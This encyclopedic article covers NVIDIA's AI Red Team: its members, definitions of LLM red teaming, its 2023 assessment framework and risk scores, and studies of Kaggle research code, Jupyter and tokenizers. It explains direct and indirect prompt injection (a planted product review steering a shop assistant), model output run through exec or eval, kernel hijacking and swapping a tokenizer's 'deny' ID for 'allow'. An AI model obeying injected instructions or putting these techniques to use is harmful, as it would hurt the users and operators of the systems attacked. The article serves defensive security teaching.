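# NVIDIA's AI Red Team and How It Assesses Machine Learning Systems

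## The team and the terms needed to follow its work

The NVIDIA AI Red Team is a group of security specialists and data scientists who attack NVIDIA's own machine learning systems. They do this with the company's permission, so that colleagues can fix weaknesses before an outsider finds them. NVIDIA is an American company that designs the processors used to train many of the largest AI models, and it also builds and runs its own models. A machine learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that people wrote. Since 2023, the team has published some of what it learns.

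### Who the team are

*Introduction to the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (Pearce and Lucas, 2023) formally introduced the group to the public on 14 June 2023. It describes a "cross-functional team made up of offensive security professionals and data scientists". Offensive security professionals break into computer systems with the owner's consent, while data scientists prepare data and build models. Pearce and Lucas presumably wanted both on the same team or on neighbouring ones because someone skilled at breaking into systems may know nothing about how training data can corrupt a model, and a skilled modeller may leave a server open to the internet. They reported that this mix was already changing careers, with security people appearing on academic papers and data scientists getting credit for CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of software flaws.

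The team works "under the banner of information security", the part of a company that protects its computers and data. It therefore starts by asking much the same question about a chatbot as about a payroll server, namely what an intruder could do with it. The team is also concerned with biased or offensive output, because Pearce and Lucas count damage to the company's reputation among the risks they look for.

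It seems safe to call Will Pearce an early leader of the team, but it is unclear who founded it. Neither the 2023 introduction nor NVIDIA's author page for Pearce names a founder or a founding date. The team existed by 2022, when the conference Swiss Cyber Storm listed Pearce as a security researcher on it. He had come from Microsoft, where he led the red team of the Azure Trustworthy ML group. The security training institute SANS, in its *Will Pearce* profile, credits him with leading the AI red teams at both companies. SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems* also says he led NVIDIA's team. Pearce later started Dreadnode with Nick Landers, and the venture firm Decibel invested in it. Decibel's *Dreadnode* makes the strongest claim, that the two men "built and augmented" the AI red teams at Microsoft, NVIDIA and other large companies. However,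 an investor has reason to flatter, and the phrase could equally describe a founder or a later recruit.

Several writers recur on NVIDIA's blog, which publishes short biographies of its contributors. Joseph Lucas, Pearce's co-author, is a principal offensive security researcher who served in the US Army at US Cyber Command. Rich Harang, a principal security architect with a doctorate in statistics, earlier led research on detecting malicious software with machine learning. Becca Lynch came to offensive security from anomaly detection, and Daniel Teixeira from more than a decade of penetration testing, which means trying to break into computer systems to test their security. Leon Derczynski is a research scientist and a professor in Copenhagen who heads garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses. Only Lynch's biography lists her as a member of the AI Red Team.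 The other four are connected to the team by their bylines, since all five signed a post of practical advice that it published in October 2025.

A newer group at NVIDIA is easily confused with the AI Red Team because their purposes are similar. In July 2026 the company advertised for a "founding technical leader" of an AI Safety and Security Engineering team. According to the advertisement, *Distinguished Engineer, AI Safety and Security Engineering* (2026), the team builds defensive AI-powered tools that find and patch software vulnerabilities. The advertisement does not describe the team as a successor to the AI Red Team. The Next Web's *Nvidia is building an AI safety team* treats the hiring as a commercial bet that safer AI will sell more chips.

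### Two activities with one name

Red teaming means playing the attacker. According to garak's *What is red-teaming?*, the practice spread from the military to information security and then to machine learning evaluation. In information security, a red team attacks a whole system and may target the network, the servers or staff passwords, within limits agreed with the owner.

The other activity is red teaming a language model, which in the narrow sense means writing prompts until the model produces something it should not. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next; given "The parcel left the warehouse on", it might continue with a day of the week. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. If an online shop uses a language model for its customer chat, the prompt holds the shop's standing instructions, the customer's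 message and perhaps the customer's order record, joined into a single stretch of text.

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed dozens of people who red-team language models, including security professionals, academics, hobbyists and artists. They used grounded theory, which builds categories from what interviewees report instead of starting from a hypothesis. They define the activity as limit-seeking, non-malicious and manual, and as dependent on a team effort and an "alchemist mindset", meaning that practitioners stop trying to explain the model and go by trial and hunch. They sorted 35 techniques under twelve strategies. Some techniques change only the form of a request, for example by putting it into code. In others, the attacker argues with the model or moves the conversation into a fictional world where the usual limits seem not to apply.

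Interviews are good evidence of what practitioners do, but not of what works. The "non-malicious" trait may also partly reflect who agreed to talk, since people who attack models in order to steal had little reason to sit for a recorded interview. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* (LLM stands for large language model), the February 2025 post that brought the study to developers, uses the stronger wording "never malicious". It also dates the practice to 2023, which is slightly late. Shrivastava (2023), in *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI*, describes a Kenyan lawyer whom OpenAI hired a month before it launched ChatGPT, one of about 50 outside experts who tested its models.

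NVIDIA's own definition is broader than the one in the study. It covers systematic testing of models, and of systems that contain them, for vulnerabilities and behaviours that put those systems at risk. "Manual" has dropped out, which leaves room for automatic scanners. NVIDIA then divides the work in two:

- *Security red teaming* tests whether an attack can breach confidentiality, integrity or availability, the traditional properties that security people protect. A tester of the shop's chat would try to make it reveal another customer's address.
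- *Content-based red teaming* tests whether a model under pressure breaks the rules for its behaviour. The tester would try to make the chat insult a customer, or promise a refund that the shop never offered.

NVIDIA wants staff with a security background to assess breaches, and ethics or legal specialists to assess bad content. The company has both a "skilled LLM red team" and a "skilled AI red team", which check its models and infrastructure before release, and it does not explain how they divide the work. It says it postpones the release of a model that falls short, but gives no example.

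Derczynski co-wrote the study and the post, leads garak, and founded the academic interest group whose definition NVIDIA also cites as an inspiration. The definitions agree partly because some of the same people wrote them.

A red teamer needs only one failure to show that a failure is possible. On a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts, a poor score reveals weaknesses, but a perfect score proves little about security because developers can patch a model against public prompts or include them in its training. Red-team results are hard to summarize in a count because any single failure qualifies. In August 2023 NVIDIA entered its NeMo language-model software in a public challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON, as the company's *Strength in Numbers* announced. Shrivastava reports that more than 2,000 people held nearly 17,000 conversations with eight models and found about 2,700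 flaws. Some participants got a model to contradict itself and others obtained instructions for secretly watching a person, so the total doesn't measure how dangerous the flaws were.

### The security vocabulary

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the model. For example, a customer tells a shop's chat assistant to drop its rules and reveal a discount code. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the text in a document, email or file that the model will receive later. For example, somebody posts a product review containing an instruction to recommend a fraudulent website, and the next customer who asks for a summary of the reviews gets that recommendation. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models and has developed benchmarks with NVIDIA, measures how systems respond to such "malicious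 instructions embedded in external content". Both forms work because a model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

Injection does not succeed every time. Harang told Dark Reading, for *Nvidia Embraces LLMs & Commonsense Cybersecurity Strategy* (2024), that a conventional exploit can be nearly 100% reliable, while attacks on language models are generally less reliable, in part because developers build randomness into the models' answers. This gives only limited protection, since an attacker can usually try again and a poisoned review remains a threat to every customer who asks for a summary.

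An agent is a language model connected to tools, together with the software (the harness) that lets it act over several steps. If the shop gives its assistant tools for looking up orders, paying refunds and sending email, the assistant can respond to a complaint by finding the order, checking the date against the returns policy, paying the refund and emailing the customer. An injected instruction that previously made the assistant write a bad reply could now make it pay out money.

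Remote code execution is an attacker's ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. Pearce and Lucas mention that attackers can gain this ability when a developer carelessly passes a model's output to `exec` or `eval`, two functions in the programming language Python that run any text they receive as code. Suppose the shop's manager can ask the assistant for a sales chart, the assistant writes a small program to draw it, and the server runs that program. Anyone who can add text to the prompt may then influence what the server does.

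A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, write or contact. The shop could run every chart program in a container that holds one file of sales figures, where malicious code would find no passwords to steal. Operators can confine an entire agent in the same way. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* describes OpenShell, an open-source NVIDIA tool that runs each agent in a sandbox and lets the operator decide which files, networks, tools, processes and credentials the agent may use. (The headline repeats the judgement of an NVIDIA vice-president, who was launching the product.)

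Egress control limits which outside network addresses a system may contact. If the shop's server can reach only the payment provider, a program that has copied the customer list cannot send it anywhere else. Ordinary software outside the model enforces both sandboxes and egress rules. Security people call such restrictions deterministic controls because no prompt can change them.

### What the team publishes

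Daniel Rohrer, NVIDIA's vice-president of software security, told Shrivastava that the number of security professionals who know how to game AI systems was "vanishingly small", and that NVIDIA was giving crash courses to security engineers and to companies that use its hardware. He said there was an "amplification factor" because if NVIDIA can teach red teaming to the companies that rely on its processors, they all get it right. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in those companies succeeding.

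A good part of the public record of the team's work concerns teaching. At Black Hat USA 2023, a security conference in Las Vegas, the team ran a two-day course with more than 20 interactive notebooks and 200 slides. The course ranged from the basics of numerical programming to attacks on language models, and taught a working method based on the team's own assessment framework. NVIDIA reported afterwards that most of the attendees' industries were "just beginning their journey", and it scheduled another course for Black Hat's European conference that December.

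The team also releases tools, including one for Jupyter, the notebook software many researchers use to write and run code. The team often encounters Jupyter in its operations. NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Security of Jupyter Environments* presents jupysec, an extension that checks a Jupyter installation against nearly 100 rules. Each rule matches something the team identified as a likely weakness, a path for attack or a trace of an intruder. For every finding, jupysec shows the offending line, explains the risk and recommends a repair. The user makes the repair, because an automatic change might break working software. Team members also spoke about Jupyter security at conferences in 2023. TROOPERS's *Jupysec* advertises a talk on the tool, and PyVideo's *Post exploitation in Jupyter Environments* advertises one on what attackers do once they are inside.

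NVIDIA does not publish the team's internal assessment reports. The October 2025 advice post refers to "numerous and diverse" systems the team has evaluated, but outsiders cannot tell what share of them had a given flaw. The posts are lessons that their authors chose to share, and some also promote NVIDIA products, as *Defining LLM Red Teaming* does with the company's guardrail software. Where a post explains how a flaw works, other engineers can examine the explanation for themselves. But the posts are weak evidence of how common a flaw is, or of how well NVIDIA's own systems have held up.

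NVIDIA's *AI Red Team*, the company's running list of the team's posts, begins soon after the introduction of June 2023. Two posts on prompt injection appeared on 3 and 4 August 2023, followed by a study of research code, an account of the training course and advice on securing language-model applications. The four posts from 2024 covered tokenizers (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes), alarms for stolen model files, the team's conference work and sandboxes for code that models write. NVIDIA lists ten posts for 2025. They include the definition of red teaming and a scale of agent autonomy in February, a post on shared caches in April, attacks through images in the summer, an attack model and an argument about CVEs in September, and three posts on practical flaws, coding tools and code execution in October and November. The five posts from 2026 covered image-reading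 models and sandboxing in January, instruction files that mislead coding agents in April, generating shell commands with small models in May, and safer deployment of agents on 30 July, which was still the newest entry in late November. In August 2026, two NVIDIA researchers presented AgentBreaker, an open-source scanner for agents, at Black Hat. SC Media's *Open-source tool makes red teaming AI agents up to 125x cheaper* (2026) describes them by job title, as a security researcher and a data scientist, so their connection to the AI Red Team is uncertain.

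## The 2023 assessment framework

The June 2023 introduction included a chart, which Pearce and Lucas call a framework, that the team uses to guide its assessments. It puts NVIDIA's security requirements, the kinds of testing, the stages of building a model and the underlying technology on a single page, so that testers, engineers and managers can refer to the same part of it when they discuss a flaw. The chart is meant to settle in advance which risks an assessment addresses, which activities it requires and which systems are in scope. Testers can add new attack techniques without redrawing it. Pearce and Lucas say that the chart is not specific to red teaming, which they regard as a small part of a working security programme for machine learning.

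### The layers of the chart

At the top is governance, risk and compliance (GRC), the part of an organisation that sets security requirements and checks that staff meet them. The team looks for three kinds of risk on its behalf:

- *Technical risk*: a technical flaw lets somebody compromise a machine learning system or the process that builds it.
- *Reputational risk*: a model performs or behaves in a way that reflects badly on the company. Releasing a model with a broad effect on society can fall under this heading.
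- *Compliance risk*: a system breaks a rule, and the company pays fines or loses business. Pearce and Lucas give the payment-card industry's security standard and the EU's data protection law as comparisons.

The red team compares these risks to coloured lenses over one light, because each shows the same system differently. The risks can also add up. For example, a break-in through a technical flaw may damage the company's reputation, and the law may then require the company to notify the victims.

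Four assessment phases follow. Reconnaissance means gathering information about the target. For its techniques, Pearce and Lucas refer to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues from the American non-profit MITRE, of which ATLAS is specific to AI systems. Technical vulnerabilities are ordinary software or configuration flaws, such as a server without a login. Model vulnerabilities are weaknesses in the trained model itself. Harm and abuse covers malicious uses of a model, bias, and models that do not reflect the setting where people use them.

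Pearce and Lucas name five model vulnerabilities without defining them. The usual meanings are:

- *Extraction*: an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of it.
- *Evasion*: an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, for instance by splitting a fraudulent payment into amounts that a bank's fraud detector accepts.
- *Inversion*: an attacker reconstructs training data, or features of it, from the model's outputs, such as a recognisable face from a face-recognition model.
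- *Membership inference*: an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is a disclosure in itself if the data came from the patients of one clinic.
- *Poisoning*: an attacker plants or alters training data so that the model learns behaviour of the attacker's choosing.

Pearce and Lucas would divide the phases among teams, with reconnaissance and technical vulnerabilities going to an existing offensive security team, model vulnerabilities to machine learning researchers, and harm and abuse to a responsible-AI team. All the results would go into the same chart.

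The third layer divides the life of a model into eight phases. Ideation is the discussion of what the model should do. Data collection draws on public and private sources and continues after training begins. In data processing, engineers prepare the data, and in model training, an algorithm learns from it. Model evaluation checks the model for accuracy, robustness and other properties. Deployment embeds the model in a product, such as a car or a web service. During system monitoring, staff watch the running product, including parts that have little to do with the model. End-of-life is the orderly shutdown of a system the business no longer needs.

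Pearce and Lucas call this lifecycle the bottom of the stack, although their diagram shows the technology in use beneath it, followed by the corporate network and the Internet. They define a machine learning system broadly, to include the store of training data, the web server that hosts the model and any system that makes decisions based on the model's output. Each phase depends on the one before, so an intruder who compromises one will probably affect others. Pearce and Lucas care more about having a place for everything than about which product goes in which box.

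### Four published uses

Pearce and Lucas describe four uses for the chart, beginning with new prompt-injection techniques. Prompt injection is a good test of the chart because it is not among the five model vulnerabilities listed. Their example is a program that runs a language model's output as code, which they place in two columns. It belongs under model vulnerabilities because an attacker steers the model with text, and under technical vulnerabilities because the surrounding program runs whatever the model returns. Checking inputs in the ordinary software already provides one layer of defence, without waiting for a better model.

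The chart also helps a company decide where to put security boundaries. Pearce and Lucas give the example of pickle, a Python format for saving objects, including trained models. Loading a pickle file can run code hidden inside it. They suggest blocking such files outside development environments and converting production models to a format less prone to code execution, such as ONNX. Researchers can then keep using a convenient tool, while production servers never load pickle files. Pearce and Lucas would prefer no pickle files at all, but they accept this compromise.

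Privilege tiering means giving each layer or phase only the access it needs, so that an intruder in one cannot get into the next. It matters because several common research tools have weak logins or none. In 2023, according to Pearce and Lucas, MLflow (which records training experiments and stores the resulting models) required no login by default, and anyone who started an MLflow server opened the machine to attack. People often started Jupyter servers with options that removed the login. TensorBoard, which draws graphs of a training run, had no login at all. Pearce and Lucas want teams to know this and restrict network access to TensorBoard, though they do not say it should have a login. They also recommend two-factor authentication on services such as Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

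The last use is the tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident without touching a live system. Pearce and Lucas supply a blank worksheet and seven scenarios, which they admit are "maybe a little contrived":

- A web server in debug mode faces the Internet while it hosts a model that handles protected health data.
- A company has trained several models on a dataset that contained personal information, and a customer asks about it.
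- Somebody has changed files, including production models, in a storage area left open to the public.
- Somebody consistently gets past the content filters, although the models are accurate and up to date.
- A model performs worse than it should in certain regions.
- Somebody is scanning the internal network from the server that hosts a language model.
- Monitoring has caught somebody sending a well-known dataset to a model, which could be the start of an extraction attack.

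The regional case needs no attacker, so a tester who looked only for break-ins would miss it.

### The open storage bucket, worked through

The storage area in the third scenario is a bucket, which a company typically rents from a cloud provider. Pearce and Lucas leave the answers to the reader, and one plausible way to work them out is as follows.

The risk is technical at first, because an outsider has changed company files. It becomes reputational if customers have been using an altered model. It may also be a compliance risk, depending on what else was in the bucket, since training data with personal information could require the company to report the breach.

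Each assessment phase then yields a different task. Under reconnaissance, testers ask how a stranger found the bucket and whether other buckets are as easy to find. The technical vulnerability is the wrong access setting. Under model vulnerabilities, the team has to consider whether the intruder edited a model to misbehave on certain inputs, which would have the same effect as poisoning the training data but require no access to it. The intruder may also have downloaded the models, which an extraction attack would need many queries to reproduce. Under harm and abuse, the team has to test whether the altered model treats some users worse or produces dangerous content.

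The damage appears in the deployment phase of the lifecycle. Because the files passed through the bucket after evaluation, the favourable test results may not apply to the deployed model. If the bucket also held training data, the investigation has to go back to data collection, and models trained since the intrusion are suspect too. System monitoring should have caught the change.

In the layers below, the storage service was exposed directly to the Internet, with no corporate network in between. If the models were pickle files, an intruder could have hidden code in them, and every server that loaded one may be compromised.

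Pearce and Lucas ask who is responsible for the models and whether those people would know if somebody had changed them. The chart suggests who should investigate (offensive security staff for the access setting, researchers for the model's behaviour), but it has no column for owners, so a company has to add who runs the bucket and who can withdraw a model from service.

The obvious control is to close the bucket, which a competent engineer would do without a chart. The other controls follow from the chart's layers. Only the release process should have permission to write to production storage. Evaluation should end with a cryptographic signature on the approved file, and deployment should refuse any file whose signature does not match. A safer file format removes the hidden code. The chart is useful here mainly as a reminder to check the training data and the loading servers, which people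 might forget once the bucket is closed.

### No scale and no pass mark

Pearce and Lucas acknowledge that their method "does not prescribe behaviors or processes" and aims to organise them. They say that staff can rate technical vulnerabilities by risk, but they publish no scale for doing so, no measure of coverage and no standard for passing. The framework shows which areas nobody has examined, but it doesn't distinguish an area that received one hurried test from one that received a month of work.

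Later guides supply some of what is missing. OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has a guide to red teaming generative AI with four severity levels, from critical for immediate safety or security risks to low for minor issues to track (OWASP, 2025). The guide also proposes measures such as the rate at which testers discover flaws, the rate of false alarms, how well repairs work and coverage. OWASP warns that recording only success or failure may be too crude, because testers have to separate a model's normal variation from a real security problem. But it expects each organisation to define its own severity levels, and it does not say how much coverage is enough.

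The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) prescribes fifteen steps, from the decision to launch a red team to follow-up after repairs. The testers report the flaws they find, and the system's managers then write a final report that weighs the likelihood of a successful attack against the expected damage. NVIDIA's chart has no comparable steps for what happens after a tester finds something, but it would fit into the Japanese process as a planning aid.

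*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists questions that any red-teaming exercise should answer, and the list is a reasonable way to check the chart. A completed worksheet identifies the system under test and the type of vulnerability the testers want to find. It also partly determines who should be on the team, but it does not define the criteria for success.

### NVIDIA's separate risk scores

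*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate, company-wide procedure that NVIDIA uses to score models, applicable from August 2025. It defines frontier models as general-purpose models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence, and reports that NVIDIA was not developing any. Very few developers ever have such a model, so the procedure matters mostly for NVIDIA's less advanced products.

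A preliminary assessment during design gives each model a risk level from MR1 to MR5. The assessor looks at intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest level on any of these criteria decides. Here are the criteria in shortened form, with the approval that each level requires:

| | MR1 | MR2 | MR3 | MR4 | MR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Retail, entertainment, no stated industry | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Defence and security | None listed |
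| Capabilities | Object detection, recommendation, translation | Text generation, image or speech synthesis | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Many undefined capabilities |
| Autonomy | Answers requests only | Deterministic agent | Non-deterministic agent | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Autonomous agent without user approval |
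| Approval | Engineers document test results | Engineers document test results | Engineers document results and safeguards, with periodic review | Detailed assessment, approval by business unit leader | Detailed assessment, approval by independent committee |

Ordinary safeguards do not lower the level. The vision software of an automated vehicle remains MR3 even if it makes no mistakes. A developer can bring a model down from MR5 to MR4 only by testing it under defined conditions and then technically restricting it to them. Moving a product from transport to defence raises it from MR3 to MR4, and a business unit leader has to approve the release. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple scheme has known reliability problems. For example, an assessor using the table could describe the same chat model as text generation (MR2) or as a model with many distinct capabilities (MR4).

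The detailed assessment scores each hazard, meaning each way the product could cause harm, from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4. Each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2, with the higher number for the worse case. For example, a hidden fault scores 2 on detectability and an easily detected one scores 0.5. Suppose the altered model in the bucket is rated a permanent, instantaneous, hidden and random hazard. The two brackets come to 4 each, and the score is 16 if such tampering is very improbable and 64 if it is highly probable. A signature check that makes tampering easy to detect would reduce the score of 64 to 40.

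The scoring formula has weaknesses. The score depends most on a probability that a red team can seldom measure, since one successful attack shows that a flaw exists but not how often criminals will use it. Severity consists only of duration and speed, so a fault that misleads one customer can score as high as one that misleads a million. The template for the procedure gives a disinformation hazard an initial score of 49, which the formula cannot produce (the possible values jump from 48 to 64), so nobody seems to have calculated it. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact number gives little insight and that comparisons between models and types of risk are more useful.

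In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers for the organisation SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. NVIDIA received 16%, against a median of 18%, a high of 34% for Anthropic and a low of 8% for Cohere. It did best on governance, at 23%, and worst on analysing and evaluating risk, at 11%. Stelling and colleagues call NVIDIA's formula sophisticated but find no apparent link between it and any scenario of how harm would occur. The scores rate written commitments, so they are weak evidence of how thoroughly NVIDIA tests. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of one of the twelve developers, G42, which came third.

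The chart does include scenarios, though only as exercises, and combining the two documents would make sense. However, they use different categories. The chart places each finding by lifecycle phase and location in the infrastructure, while the scoring template has fields for an asset, a source of hazard and one of NVIDIA's principles for trustworthy AI. Simkin and colleagues do include red teaming. Human testers probe models and each of their safeguards, and garak, which co-author Derczynski leads, is a "highest-priority assessment" before release.

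### Does the chart look too narrowly at models?

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teaming has drifted from its purpose. Military red teams, which they trace back to Prussian war games, existed to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. They argue that AI red teams mostly look for flaws in finished generative models and neglect the organisations, users and other software around them. They also argue that testing a finished system comes too late to ask whether the company should have built it.

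The paper proposes red teaming on two levels. Macro-level red teaming examines the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Micro-level red teaming examines the model, using the strategies that Inie, Stray and Derczynski collected from practitioners. The paper adds a "meta" level for risks that arise when models, people and other agents interact. Its recommendations include combining red teaming with conventional testing, building channels for reporting flaws to everyone affected, passing findings between the two levels, and watching for changes in behaviour after release. The paper makes an argument without its own experiment or survey, and it bases its account of current practice on earlier literature.

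The main criticism does not apply to NVIDIA's chart, which was published two years earlier. Only one of its four assessment phases is about weaknesses of the model itself, and its lifecycle has a counterpart for nearly every stage that Majumdar and colleagues list, including retirement. The team also works within information security, a field whose experience Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to use. Many of the team's later posts also deal with research code, sandboxes and other software around a model.

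The chart covers the early stages less well. Majumdar and colleagues would have a red team at the inception stage ask whether a problem needs AI, who might be worse off because of the project and what the system must never do. NVIDIA's chart has an ideation phase, but reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities and model vulnerabilities all need something to attack. Only harm and abuse can apply to a system that is still only planned, and Pearce and Lucas give no example of this. Design has no phase of its own, although Majumdar and colleagues would use that stage to study how people might come to rely on a system too much.

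The chart also starts from risks to the company, and its first goal is to address the risks that "our organization cares about". It therefore covers harm to other people only as damage to reputation, as a breach of a rule, or in the harm-and-abuse column. This focus is natural for a company's security department, and adding that column was a real step for security staff who rarely thought about bias. But a harm that never became public and broke no law would have no obvious place among the three risks at the top.

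The June 2023 chart barely covers the interactions between agents that concern Majumdar and colleagues. The team later published a scale of agent autonomy in a separate post, and none of the team's posts that NVIDIA lists appears to revise the chart. Majumdar and colleagues admit that their own proposal needs tools nobody has built, and that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically.

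### Teaching the method, and its use elsewhere

The team's main effort to teach its method to others was a two-day course at Black Hat USA 2023. Black Hat's *BHUS23 Training Map* (2023) lists it among the conference's August classes. According to NVIDIA, the course had a module on each of the five model vulnerabilities and one on assessments. It had none on ordinary technical vulnerabilities, presumably because security professionals already knew them. The course was therefore closer than the chart to the narrow practice that Majumdar and colleagues describe. Attendees asked many questions about how likely attacks on machine learning systems were, which the chart cannot show.

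NVIDIA and Dreadnode taught the course together when it ran again at Black Hat in August 2024. NVIDIA's *Discover How AI Is Revolutionizing Cybersecurity at Black Hat and DEF CON* lists the trainers as Erick Galinkin and Rich Harang of NVIDIA and Will Pearce of Dreadnode. Pearce co-authored the chart, so the 2024 course probably taught the method too.

There is little evidence that other organisations use the chart. Pearce and Lucas invited readers to adopt and adapt it, and 80 Level's *NVIDIA Intoduces Its AI Red Team's Methodology* repeated the invitation to game developers. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists garak among its recommended tools and MITRE's ATLAS among its references, but not NVIDIA's chart. OWASP profiles the red-teaming practice of five unnamed organisations, and none resembles the chart. No outside organisation appears to have published an assessment that follows it. Some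 attendees may well use it at work, since they took the notebooks home, but companies rarely publish their internal worksheets.

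## Flaws in the software around a model: research code, tokenizers, model files and caches

The team has published four studies of the software around a model, most of which would fall under technical vulnerabilities in the 2023 chart. They cover the code researchers write, the tokenizer that turns text into numbers, the files that hold trained models, and the memory a server reuses between requests. Three of them date from 2023 and 2024, and some of the tools and file formats they discuss have changed since.

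### Research code on Kaggle

In October 2023, NVIDIA published *Analyzing the Security of Machine Learning Research Code*. The team had examined a public collection of about 140 gigabytes of code from Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning competitions. It left out code written in R and analysed about 3.5 million Python files and Jupyter notebooks, all run on Kaggle between April 2020 and August 2023.

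The team checked some of the code by hand but relied mostly on two open-source scanners. TruffleHog searches for passwords and access keys, and the team kept only those that still worked. Semgrep searches source code for risky patterns. The team ran 162 of its rules, some for Python in general and some that the security company Trail of Bits maintains for machine learning. Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022) explains that such rules are useful because many libraries use pickle without making this obvious, so even careful developers can end up relying on a format whose files can hide code.

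| What the team counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Working credentials for outside services | more than 140 |
| Pickle files loaded through the libraries pandas, joblib and NumPy | more than 45,000 |
| Direct imports of pickle | almost 5,000 |
| Direct imports of ONNX, a safer format | 9 |
| Imports of four common libraries for testing models against attack | 0 |
| Imports of Fairlearn, which checks models for unfairness | 34 |
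| Imports of PyDP, which protects the privacy of training data | 1 |

The credentials gave access to accounts at services such as OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and GitHub. The team reported them to Kaggle on 24 August 2023, and Kaggle took steps to reduce the risk. Many notebooks also looped through folders and loaded each file with NumPy's pickle option switched on, so a single malicious file could run an attacker's code. Some researchers had misspelled the names of libraries, for example `panda` for `pandas`. Criminals publish malicious packages under such misspellings, so a typo can install malware. The team found nobody loading models from easily hijacked sources, and Google's Safe Browsing service flagged none of the web addresses in the code.

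The counts show that these habits exist, but they are a poor measure of how dangerous the code was. NVIDIA thinks attackers could exploit only a subset of the findings, since a pickle file does harm only if an attacker can supply or alter it. The number of findings in a category also depends on how many rules Semgrep has for it. Kaggle keeps successive versions of the same notebook, so one careless line may appear many times among the 45,000 findings. The team counted each credential once but does not mention doing the same for Semgrep's findings. The team may also have counted imports in a smaller set of files. Almost 5,000 imports of pickle would be about one for every 700 files, which seems too few to place it among the 50 most imported modules, as NVIDIA does.

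The absence of attack testing probably reflects Kaggle more than machine learning in general, because competitions reward accuracy and contestants have little reason to train a model on inputs designed to fool it. NVIDIA acknowledges this and suggests that sponsors add such inputs to the test data. The team also ran a similar analysis on more than 300 highly ranked machine learning projects on GitHub to see whether the other habits extended beyond competitions. It reports the same range of flaws, including passwords written directly into code, but gives no counts.

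Most of the recommended controls catch mistakes before code leaves the researcher's computer. For example, a pre-commit hook runs a scanner whenever somebody commits a change. The team also released lintML, which runs two scanners with one command. Short-lived access tokens limit the damage from a leak, and an internal store of approved libraries protects against misspelled imports. NVIDIA wants these controls to slow researchers down as little as possible.

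Credential leaks have continued. In a month-long scan of public code, Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* found that four of the five most common types of working secret were related to AI, and it calls Python notebooks a "goldmine". Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, scanned 7.6 petabytes of AI training data and found 5,885 working credentials for the messaging services Slack and Mailgun alone. It also found a working Amazon key that somebody had pasted into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in a public dataset, which others copied about 18 times. Truffle Security sells secret scanning, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but working credentials are fairly hard evidence. Hugging Face now runs TruffleHog on every new or changed file and emails the user when it finds a working secret.

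### Jupyter as a way in

The team's earlier work on Jupyter shows how an attacker could use the notebooks themselves. In Jupyter, the researcher types code into a client in the browser, the client sends it to a server, and the server passes it to a kernel, the process that runs the code and holds its variables. The server may be on another machine, and an intruder could target any connection between these parts.

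NVIDIA describes several security risks in Jupyter. A Jupyter server normally accepts requests only from its own machine, but changing a setting can open it to the network. Another setting switches off the check that stops a malicious website from sending code to the server through the researcher's browser. An intruder with the right credentials can also attach a second client to a running kernel and replace a function that the researcher has already imported. The researcher would keep working in the same notebook while the altered function changed how the model trained.

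The team's checking tool, jupysec, searches for traces of such changes. In NVIDIA's example, it found a script called `10_norm.py` in a startup folder, where Jupyter would run it at every launch. The script might connect the researcher to a remote data store for convenience, or it might copy files out to an attacker, and jupysec cannot tell which. It also keeps no record between runs, so users have to compare reports to see what has changed. The tool's download page on PyPI, *JupyterLab Security Utilities*, labels it pre-alpha, a very early version. NVIDIA's announcement gives no figures for how many real problems it finds.

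Removing a password from a notebook may also not be enough to protect it. The Kaggle study mentions that credentials can leak through Jupyter's history and logs, which the team demonstrated at JupyterCon in 2023.

### Changing what a word means to the model

An intruder could use the same startup folder to tamper with a tokenizer. A language model computes with numbers, so the tokenizer splits a prompt into words or parts of words, called tokens, and replaces each one with an ID from a fixed list. The model also outputs IDs, which the tokenizer turns back into text. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, from June 2024, describes how an attacker could corrupt an application by editing the list.

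The example uses the tokenizer of BERT, an older language model from Google. It turns "deny all unauthorized users" into the IDs 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198 and 102. The first and last IDs mark the start and end of the text. The ID for "deny" is 9772, and the ID for "allow" is 3499. The tokenizer's list of words and IDs is a plain text file, so an attacker can change the number beside "deny" to 3499. The model then receives the same sentence as "allow all unauthorized users".

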